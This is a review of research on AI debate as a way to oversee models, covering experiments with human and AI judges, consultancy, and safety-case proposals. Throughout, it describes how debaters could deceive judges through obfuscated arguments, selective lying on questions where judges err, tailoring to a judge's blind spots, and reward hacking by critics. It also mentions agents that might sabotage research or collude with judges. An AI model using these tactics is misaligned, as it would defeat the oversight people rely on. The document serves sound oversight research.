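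Real debaters are imperfect, so a dishonest one might build an argument so tangled that its opponent can't find the faulty step. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The judge also has to be able to check the last step. Irving and colleagues stress that debate works only if debaters cannot fake the evidence they reveal, since nobody can usefully debate whether a hidden coin landed heads. In their own small experiment, two AIs argued about which digit an image showed by revealing single pixels, which they could not misreport, to an image classifier acting as judge. When the classifier saw only six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

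### An argument about an alien ship

Most experiments with human judges use reading-comprehension questions about short stories. The debaters have read the story, but the judge hasn't, or has had only a few minutes to skim it. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a story in which an automated alien ship has carried off a group of people, and the judge has to identify the ship's main concern. The right answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters pursuing them.

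Both writers quote the ship's warning that "My masters will be displeased" if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending the right answer adds that the story never mentions bounty hunters, while the one defending the wrong answer argues that masters who want their captives unharmed are probably bounty hunters.

Each side then gets a rebuttal. The rebuttal to the right answer is that it hides the masters' ill intent, since the passengers were caught "like rabbits in a snare". The rebuttal to the wrong answer includes a new quotation from the ship: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you."

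Every quotation here is genuine, including those that support the false conclusion. The opponent helps by quoting the line about questioning and examining, which a writer defending the bounty hunters would have left out. The opponent's presence also makes a missing quotation informative. A judge who hasn't read the story can't confirm that it never mentions bounty hunters, but if it did, the writer defending them would surely have quoted the passage.

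### Consultancy

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, a comparison without an opponent, to test what an opponent adds. A single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, and the judge can question the expert before deciding. They designed it as a worst case of a common way to train LLMs, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound right whether or not it is.

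The one-sided persuasion experiments have almost the same structure. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that ordinary use of an AI does too, when a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. The main difference is that an ordinary model is usually right much more than half the time.

A judge's accuracy in consultancy depends directly on the agreement rates. If *T* is the agreement rate when the consultant argues for the truth, and *F* the rate when the consultant argues for a falsehood, then

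accuracy = ½*T* + ½(1 − *F*) = ½ + (*T* − *F*) / 2.

A consultant who is equally convincing whether arguing for the right or the wrong answer therefore leaves the judge at 50% accuracy, however persuasive the consultant is. Liu and colleagues' quiz can also be scored as a consultancy, by averaging people's accuracy after Claude's honest advice and after its deceptive advice. The average is 68.8%, compared with 70.2% for people who took the quiz alone, so people did slightly worse with advice that was right half the time than with no advice.

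### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

The first experiments found no added benefit from hearing arguments for both sides. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 194 online workers had 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. Some saw only the story. Others also saw short quotations that professional writers had picked to support each answer, and a third condition added the writers' arguments. Workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and quotations, so adding the arguments gave no further improvement.

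The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so Parrish and colleagues added the rebuttals described above and gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes per judgement. After both rounds, judges were right 72.2% of the time when they saw the arguments and 74.8% when they saw only the quotations. The difference could be due to chance, and it disappeared when the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure.

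In both experiments, every comparison group except the story-only one got the same quotations, so the experiments measured what arguments add to evidence. The later experiments hid the story completely, so judges depended on the debaters for evidence as well as arguments.

Michael and colleagues used skilled human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The software marked genuine quotations, so judges knew which words came from the story. Judges started out close to 50–50 on almost every question and ended up right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers added consultancy partway through the study and the group of debaters changed over time.

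When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, having an opponent made no clear difference, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges were more accurate in those cases (87%) than when it argued for the right answer (74%), whereas dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time.

A few months later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from GPT-4 Turbo by having it write 16 versions of each argument and use the one a model rated most persuasive. The judges were 21 trained people, or GPT-4 Turbo itself without the story. Both methods had the same total limit of 900 words.

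| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The figure for unaided human judges comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the gain over unaided judging is less certain than the gain over consultancy. Human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read the transcript. Questions let a judge steer the debaters towards whatever is still unclear, which adapts the debate to that judge, but here the opponent seems to have raised the important points without being asked.

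Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate between LLMs helps an LLM judge on nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw the same material as the debaters but was usually a weaker model.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. When a text was hidden from the judges, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than when answering alone, though judges did better still when they could read the text themselves. When nothing was hidden, debate helped little or not at all. GPT-3.5 gained slightly as a judge, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did worse with debate than alone on the text-only tasks.

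Consultancy is easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the consultant has to argue for a wrong answer half the time. So they also analysed cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On tasks with a hidden text, that answer was right 88% of the time, so a judge could score 88% by always agreeing. Judges were more accurate overall with such a consultant than with a debate where one side defended its own answer and the other had to oppose it, but they were much better at catching wrong answers in the debate. For training, catching errors may matter more than overall accuracy, since a judge who accepts a convincing mistake rewards the AI for making it.

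### When the persuaders get better

Khan and colleagues' most important result is that the judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive, but fell as consultants did. They built debaters of different strengths from four LLMs, partly by changing how many drafts each could choose from. They measured persuasiveness by how often the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, picked a debater's answer, whether or not it was right.

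More persuasive consultants may make a judge less accurate because they have less room to improve when defending true answers. Suppose a consultant argues for true and false answers equally often, and convinces the judge 90% of the time when the answer is true and 50% when it is false. The judge is then right 70% of the time. If a better consultant raises those rates to 95% and 75%, the judge's accuracy falls to 60%. Khan and colleagues add that LLMs trained to be honest start out poor at defending wrong answers, so choosing among many drafts helps them more with those answers.

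In a debate between two copies of the same model, clearer writing or a more confident tone helps both sides, so the judge's accuracy changes only if the extra skill helps one side more than the other. Khan and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, and rated each model separately for defending right and wrong answers. A lead of *d* points means winning a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the contests, so a lead of 100 points gives 64% and a lead of 200 gives 76%. Every model had a higher rating when defending right answers, and this lead grew as the models became more persuasive overall. Accuracy also rose when two other LLMs served as judges.

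The evidence from human judges is thinner. Khan and colleagues found that people were less accurate when judging debates between weaker models. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, replacing GPT-4 with more skilled human experts raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debates and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancies. Both changes fit the pattern, but either could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues found a smaller truth advantage for GPT-5 than for human advisors, which would also fit, but that difference could be due to chance too.

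Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that truth's advantage in debate may not always grow as debaters improve. Across their tasks, stronger debaters made judges only slightly more accurate. When nothing was hidden from the judge, the advantage of right answers did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill. The debate experiments that compared weaker and stronger persuaders also included no models newer than 2024, and the trend they found might not continue with more skilled liars.

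### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges who couldn't see the story had no reason to prefer either answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics to judge claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued for one or both sides, citing research the team had supplied, and the judges could ask questions.

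Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. The opponent helped mainly by keeping judges who were already right from changing their answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from the wrong answer to the right one in about 15% of both debates and consultancies. They switched from right to wrong in 23% of consultancies but only 9% of debates.

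Unsure judges benefited most from debate. Among those who started with the right answer but were at most 40% confident in it, 41% abandoned it in consultancies and 12% in debates. Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage among unsure people who heard only one persuader, so an opponent may be most useful to those people.

The consultancies also show that truth can have an advantage while people become less accurate. When the consultant disagreed with them, judges who were wrong switched to the right answer 75% of the time, and judges who were right switched to the wrong answer 51% of the time, a 24-point advantage for truth. But judges started out right in more of these conversations, so the consultant misled the judge in about 71 of them and corrected a mistake in about 62.

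The sceptics were a weaker test of prior belief than they seem, because their initial accuracy on these particular claims was only 2 to 4 percentage points below that of people with mainstream views. Debate beat consultancy by about 5 points among sceptics, a difference that could be due to chance, and by 15 points in the mainstream group.

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues published *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which reports a test with a more capable model and no source text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. The statements in one pair differed on whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or focused on exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three short rounds,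 and each human judge read one debate.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. With a single consultant it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, no clear change. However, the judges in the debate group started below 50%, so even guessing again at random would be expected to raise their accuracy. The percentages match 38 right answers from 92 judges before the debate and 53 after it, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that debate moved judges towards the truth, but it doesn't show that they could reliably recognise the truth afterwards.

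Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that could be chance. Combining several judges' answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Similarly, in Khan and colleagues' debates about hidden stories, pooling up to six judges' answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to at least 95%.

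LLM judges benefited less consistently from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Both models knew far more about the topics than the human judges, so the debaters had less to teach them and more chances to talk them out of correct answers.

### When does a weaker judge benefit from a critic?

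*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain why LLM judges respond so differently. The experiments used programming problems and abstract puzzles, where a computer can confirm the right answer and the judge sees everything. One model proposed an answer and defended it. A second model, the critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. No model had to defend an assigned answer, which removes the main objection to consultancy as a comparison.

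The critic helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting a smaller share of wrong answers, down by 7 to 10 percentage points, without rejecting many more right ones.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These judges also checked less of the work themselves once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's disagreement instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic knows something the judge doesn't and the judge checks what the critic points out. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the results fit the theory that truth does best when listeners can verify what they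 hear.

Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that three rounds were no better than one. Much of an opponent's value may therefore come from a single good objection, at least for LLM judges and models not trained specifically for debate.

### What produced the gain?

Verified quotations account for much of the benefit in the hidden-story experiments. In Khan and colleagues' test with GPT-4 Turbo as both debater and judge, the judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote the story, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Argument thus helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. Parrish and colleagues likewise found that quotations helped readers and arguments did not. Without verification, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer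 was right.

But consultants could quote too, so quotations do not explain why debate beat consultancy. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and pairs of human debaters only 3.5%, yet judges were more accurate after debates. Who chose the evidence mattered more than how much of the story was revealed. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of their failed consultancies. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage.

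These experiments closely resemble Milgrom and Roberts's model, in which speakers can hide facts but not fake them, and opposing interests lead each side to reveal what the other would omit. Most of the remaining errors look fixable. In debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had often missed the best evidence or chosen evidence poorly (46% of these debates in Michael and colleagues' study and 67% in Khan and colleagues'). A more capable honest debater would make these mistakes less often, though a more capable dishonest one might also mislead judges more effectively.

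The benefit is smaller when the debaters have no hidden text to quote. The table compares the experiments with human judges that tested both methods, except GPT-4's 2023 debates.

| Experiment | Debaters | Evidence | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Verified quotations from a hidden story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Verified quotations from a hidden story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
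| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Citations of research | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | The debaters' own statements | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

Debate leads consultancy by about 10 points in every row, although the last of these leads could be due to chance. The gain over unaided judging varies much more. Khan and colleagues' judges gained 28 points and Rahman and colleagues' only 7, even though both groups started a little above 60% and so had similar room to improve. The two experiments also used different debaters and differently selected judges. Still, the obvious explanation is that a quotation from the story usually settles a question about the story, whereas a judge who is given a citation about masks must still decide whether the study is sound and whether other studies disagree.

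An opponent's usefulness therefore seems to depend on how the judge can check a claim. If the judge can check it by reasoning alone, as with a program that fails on a particular input, the opponent can point out the flaw and the judge can confirm it. If checking requires a source, the debaters need one the judge trusts. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to rest on quotations from trusted publications, experimental data or simulations. They also point out that some of a strong model's knowledge may not be traceable to any source. When a debate depends on such knowledge, an honest debater and a liar can make equally specific and confident claims, and the judge may have no way to choose between them.

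The debaters in all of these results did not know their judge in advance, except in one part of Rahman and colleagues' study. There, GPT-4o judged the debates while playing each human participant, using that person's demographics and views on COVID-19. The judge was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters were also given this profile and 77.3% when they were not, so tailoring by both sides did not visibly reduce accuracy. But the difference is small, and a model playing a sceptic may not respond to a tailored argument as a real sceptic would.

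## Can debate oversee AI if the debaters tailor arguments to the judge?

In most debate experiments, the judge only picks an answer. If a developer used debate for training, each verdict would also change the debaters, so honesty would become more common only where it wins more often than it loses. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) introduced a mathematical framework for studying when that happens. A much simpler model is enough to show the role of tailoring.

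Let the honest side's chance of winning be

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*q* + *h* − *d*)),

where *q* is truth's advantage without tailoring, *h* is what the honest side gains by tailoring its arguments to the judge, and *d* is what its opponent gains. This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%. With *q* set to 1, the results are as follows.

| Honest side's gain (*h*) | Opponent's gain (*d*) | Honest side wins |
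|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 38% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 82% |

Tailoring changes truth's advantage only if one side gains more from it than the other (an interaction effect). If the dishonest side gains 1.0 more than the honest side, truth's advantage disappears, and if it gains 1.5 more, training rewards dishonesty in 62% of debates. The dishonest side could gain more if it has more arguments to choose from.

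The larger truth's initial advantage, the more the dishonest side could gain over the honest side from tailoring while debate still worked. Khan and colleagues' human judges, who were given checked quotations, were right 88% of the time, which corresponds to a *q* of about 2.0. The 58% in Carro and colleagues' debates corresponds to a *q* of only about 0.3. The only direct test of tailoring is reassuring but weak. Rahman and colleagues gave both debaters a profile of a simulated judge, and accuracy rose slightly, by as much as if the honest side had gained 0.07 more than its opponent.

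Even if honesty wins on average, training could favour a debater that lies selectively. If the honest side won 73% of debates on four-fifths of questions but only 38% on the rest, a debater that was always honest would win 66% overall. A debater that could recognise the questions on which judges go wrong, and lied only on those, would win 71%.

### Training can do the tailoring

Debaters can adapt to a judge without being given a profile of them. If the same judge rules on thousands of debates, training will favour whatever persuades that judge. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing its task any better.

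Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent prevents reward hacking. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model also played a critic, which earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for evaluation.

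As training without a critic continued, the solutions won more and more approval, but the judge's verdicts became less accurate and the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell. Adding a critic kept the verdicts informative for much longer and kept the share of correct solutions near its peak, which was also slightly higher (74.7% compared with 72.6%). Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

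However, this worked only after the researchers limited the critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think "hacking the judge is probably the default result" unless developers restrict the players. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, on easier problems, in which solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

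These results come from mathematics, where the judge can check at least some of the steps. The judge could also solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. An opponent may offer less protection on questions where the judge can neither check the steps nor find the answer itself.

### Judges who already have a view

Rahman and colleagues found that debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19 despite their existing opinions. Carro and colleagues tested AI judges by instructing them to hold either a right or a wrong general belief about each topic. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate reinforced the assigned belief. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the right belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the wrong one. When given the wrong belief, GPT-5.2 also became less accurate with debate, but three other models became more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from 4% to 20%.

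These beliefs came from a prompt that told the model to answer from an assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Some models may simply have given one of these instructions more weight than the other. The results are therefore better evidence about AI judges playing a role than about people with real convictions.

The debaters in that experiment did not know what the judge believed. An earlier experiment by the same group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, gave debaters a description of the judge. It first recorded where four leading LLMs stood on 145 moral and other subjective questions. Each LLM then read about a judge who would probably disagree with it and chose which side to defend. For example, an LLM that put duty ahead of retribution might be told that the judge was vindictive and sympathetic to vigilantes. The LLMs tended to choose the side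 that suited the judge over the one they had originally favoured.

Here the debater tailors its conclusion to the judge as well as its arguments. If debaters could choose sides on a factual question, both might defend the judge's mistaken belief, and neither would correct it. Assigning them opposite sides prevents this. But the LLMs had been asked to persuade, and the questions had no right answers, so the experiment does not show that they would abandon a factual truth as readily.

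The same experiment found that when debaters took turns, whoever spoke second had a significant advantage. A judge can therefore favour one side for reasons unrelated to the question or to anyone's beliefs. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that, in debates with known answers, changing how one side presented its case moved the verdicts of 369 people 8.6 points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. Biases like these would cancel out if both sides exploited them equally well, but they would make verdicts depend more on the debaters' skill and less on the evidence.

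### From ordinary listeners to trained and AI judges

Most of the evidence on tailoring comes from people who had no training as judges, heard only one persuader, and had little reason to look for flaws. A trained judge who hears both sides should be harder to mislead. But training in how to judge debates doesn't provide knowledge of the subject, and in Jones and colleagues' experiments even people who had studied a subject were no harder to persuade about it. The small average benefit of personalisation also may not carry over to debate, because it was measured in single conversations with strangers, while a debater in training gets thousands of attempts at the same judge and finds out each time whether it won.

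AI judges can draw on more facts than people can, and they don't get tired. But every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so an argument that leads it to a wrong verdict once will probably do so again. Small models may be especially poor judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, Google's Gemma 3 4B picked the right statement 72% of the time before reading the debates and 48% afterwards, even when it was assigned no belief.

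### Mistakes that neither side can find

Obfuscated arguments would be a problem even for a judge with no biases. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that when people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often produce a long argument that both sides knew must contain a mistake, although neither could say where.

One example is the question of whether a particular 617-digit number has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater uses a quick test to show that it does. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some value and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor, and that is infeasible for a number this large. If the debate keeps narrowing to a smaller range, it will almost always end on one that contains no factor, so the judge will see a true statement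 and no sign of the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate, because the judge might see that finding factors is much harder than checking the test. Their physics arguments were harder to tell apart. One honest argument had around 30 steps when less than half of it was written out. On any single step, the two sides disagreed at most over whether it was nearly certain or 96% likely to be right, a difference few judges could reliably detect. But if 30 independent steps are each 96% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only 29%.

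A judge who can't check the step that decides the debate may instead choose the debater who seems more trustworthy. Tailoring is likely to matter most in these cases.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose changing the game so that the honest side no longer has to find the mistake. It works as follows:

1. One AI, the prover, states an answer and breaks its argument into smaller claims.
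2. The other AI, the estimator, says how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one of these claims and bets that the estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question small enough for a person to answer.

The prover earns reward by correctly predicting which way the estimates are wrong, and the estimator loses the same amount. If one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each claim a 10% chance of being false and still conclude that the argument as a whole fails. The prover can't earn much reward, because it doesn't know which estimate to bet against. If it picks one of the nine true claims, the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If it hides the mistake among ten more claims in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point.

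Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can, on average, keep a dishonest prover's reward low. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion holds despite small changes in the probabilities of its parts. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies favour it still holds even if a sixth of all the studies are flawed. A chain of 30 steps is not stable, because a mistake in any one of them can invalidate the conclusion. The method therefore rejects some correct answers to avoid accepting false ones. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the original proof's definition of stability.

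The proof does not cover a judge whom the debaters can influence, because it treats the judge's answers as the standard of truth. Still, the design leaves less room for influence than an ordinary debate does. In one of the paper's examples, two AIs argue over a large software change, and the dispute narrows until it depends on which version of a library is running. The judge can look that up, and knowing the judge's politics or personality would probably not help either side.

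### What a developer would have to assume about judges

A safety case sets out, with evidence, why a developer believes a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The developer would have to show that

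- training has taught the agent to play the debate game well,
- an agent that plays well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases,
- continued training keeps that share small while the agent is in use, and
- the remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster.

The second of these claims depends on the judges. Buhl and colleagues are not worried about random errors, which should average out over many debates. For instance, if a careless judge reverses one verdict in five at random, an honest side that would have won 73% of debates still wins 64%. Training becomes less efficient but still favours honesty. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they repeatedly reward the same wrong answers.

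Tailoring can turn random errors into systematic ones. When judges have different blind spots, knowing who is judging lets a debater predict mistakes it otherwise couldn't, and training will reward it for doing so.

Buhl and colleagues also expect an AI to stand in for the human judges, so the developer has to show both that people judge well and that the AI imitates them accurately. The AI judge might misrepresent people's views on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. To reduce bias, the safety case covers only questions about AI research and excludes value judgements. Even so, Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure, and they conclude that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

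*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), co-written by three of the safety case's four authors, argues that AI safety research includes many tasks for which human judgement is systematically flawed. This could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. An accompanying post of the same title adds that debate may not help because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence, such as several arguments that rest on the same flawed experiment.

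### Hiding the judge

The simplest safeguard is not to tell the debaters who is judging. Suppose the honest side wins 80% of debates in front of half the judges and 40% in front of the other half. A debater that knows the judge can be honest with the first group and dishonest with the second, and will win 70% of its debates. A debater that doesn't know has to treat all judges alike, so it wins 60% of its debates by being honest and 40% by being dishonest. Hiding the judge's identity therefore makes honesty the better strategy, provided that truth has the advantage with the average judge.

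Hiding the judge's identity also prevents an honest debater from addressing that judge's own misunderstanding. Judges may also reveal a good deal about themselves by asking questions. Khan and colleagues found that questions didn't make judges more accurate, so a developer may lose little by not allowing them. Hiding the judge's name doesn't help if the same person or AI model decides every debate, because the debaters will adapt to that judge through training.

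### Using a panel

A panel of judges makes tailoring harder because one transcript has to persuade several people. A majority vote can also correct individual mistakes, but it amplifies any tendency the judges share, whether or not that tendency favours the truth. If eleven judges decide independently, the majority is right 75% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 25% of the time when each is right 40% of the time.

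Variety on the panel therefore matters as much as size. In the earlier example, the honest side wins over 73% of judges, or 38% when its opponent tailors more effectively. With no tailoring, the majority of an eleven-judge panel is right 95% of the time. That falls to 84% if the opponent's arguments suit only three of the judges, and to 20% if they suit all eleven.

Judges on a panel also have to make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of a panel's combined error, which implies that *K* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* reduce noise as much as *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, eleven judges reduce noise less than two independent judges would. When the researchers combined the best small AI models, the most accurate panel of three scored 89.61%, barely more than the best single model's 89.55%, because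 the models shared most of their mistakes.

Shared mistakes are even more of a problem when a model trains against the panel. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), researchers trained a model to satisfy three AI judges at once. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while the model became no more accurate. A fourth judge that wasn't used in training was also fooled more often. Judges accepted only about 1% of wrong answers when they committed to their own answer before assessing the model's. But this precaution requires a judge who can work out the answer, and debate is meant for questions where the judge can't.

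Human panels look more promising. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, a weighted vote produced the most accurate verdicts. Discussion didn't help, as people were right 63% of the time before they talked and 62% afterwards. Discussion seemed to make AI judges conform. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. When the researchers drew panels of seven judges at random from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, while panels of seven copies of the same model did slightly worse. The judges on the mixed panels also had different personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. For now, it seems safest to have varied judges vote separately.

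### Checking evidence and judges

Checked quotations limit what a dishonest debater can invent, which leaves it fewer arguments to choose from for a given judge. By the reasoning of the argument-choice model, this should shrink the interaction effect. But a debater can still select the genuine quotations that will most appeal to the judge, so the judge still needs to hear an opponent.

A developer can also mix in questions with known answers. These show which judges are reliable and give judges feedback, which people in Jones and colleagues' experiments needed before they stopped trusting a bad advisor. They can also reveal reward hacking as it develops, because the judge's approval will keep rising while accuracy on the known questions falls. Buhl and colleagues suggest such tests in subjects like mathematics, but warn that good judgement there may not carry over to questions nobody can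 check. Debaters might also learn to recognise the test questions.

Developers could also discard verdicts when the judge is unsure. In Carro and colleagues' debates, people who were at least 85% confident in their verdict were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. Only 28% of verdicts met that threshold, so a developer would need several times as many debates to get the same number of usable verdicts. This approach would fail if tailored arguments made judges confident in wrong answers.

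*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes a rule that assumes human judges will still make some errors. The AI arguing against a claim may overrule the human judge on a small share of questions, such as 1%. The claim wins only if its supporting argument would hold up despite any set of human errors up to that size.

It is hard to decide which questions the 1% refers to, because people might be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions but on most of the strange ones that trained debaters steer them towards. A commenter on the post also objected that the judgements relevant to any one claim are a tiny share of all possible judgements, so the opponent might be able to overrule every one of them and defeat even true claims. The reply was that developers could estimate the error rate by giving some questions to larger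 and more expert teams, or could raise the limit until the system stopped being useful and then lower it a little. The limit would then be a compromise between safety and usefulness, and it may not cover people's real error rate.

### Why defenders still favour debate

Defenders of debate can point out that an honest debater can tailor its arguments too. If a judge holds a mistaken belief, the honest side can address it, and its opponent may have no good answer. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether tailoring helps the dishonest side more, and a safety case needs evidence that it doesn't.

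A stronger defence is that debate can be vulnerable to tailoring and still improve on the likely alternative, which is to train a single AI on a judge's approval. That AI can also tailor its answers to the judge, and it has no opponent to object. The best evidence is Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, in which the judge became unreliable much sooner without a critic.

Buhl and colleagues, who defend debate, assume that some errors will get past the judge and that each one will do as much harm as possible. They therefore confine the agent to an offline data centre, reset it regularly, and have a separately trained model check its research papers through repeated debates. These measures are meant to prevent a small number of successful deceptions from causing a disaster. This answers the worry about tailoring only where a developer can contain the damage, which they acknowledge probably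 won't be possible for the most dangerous superhuman systems.
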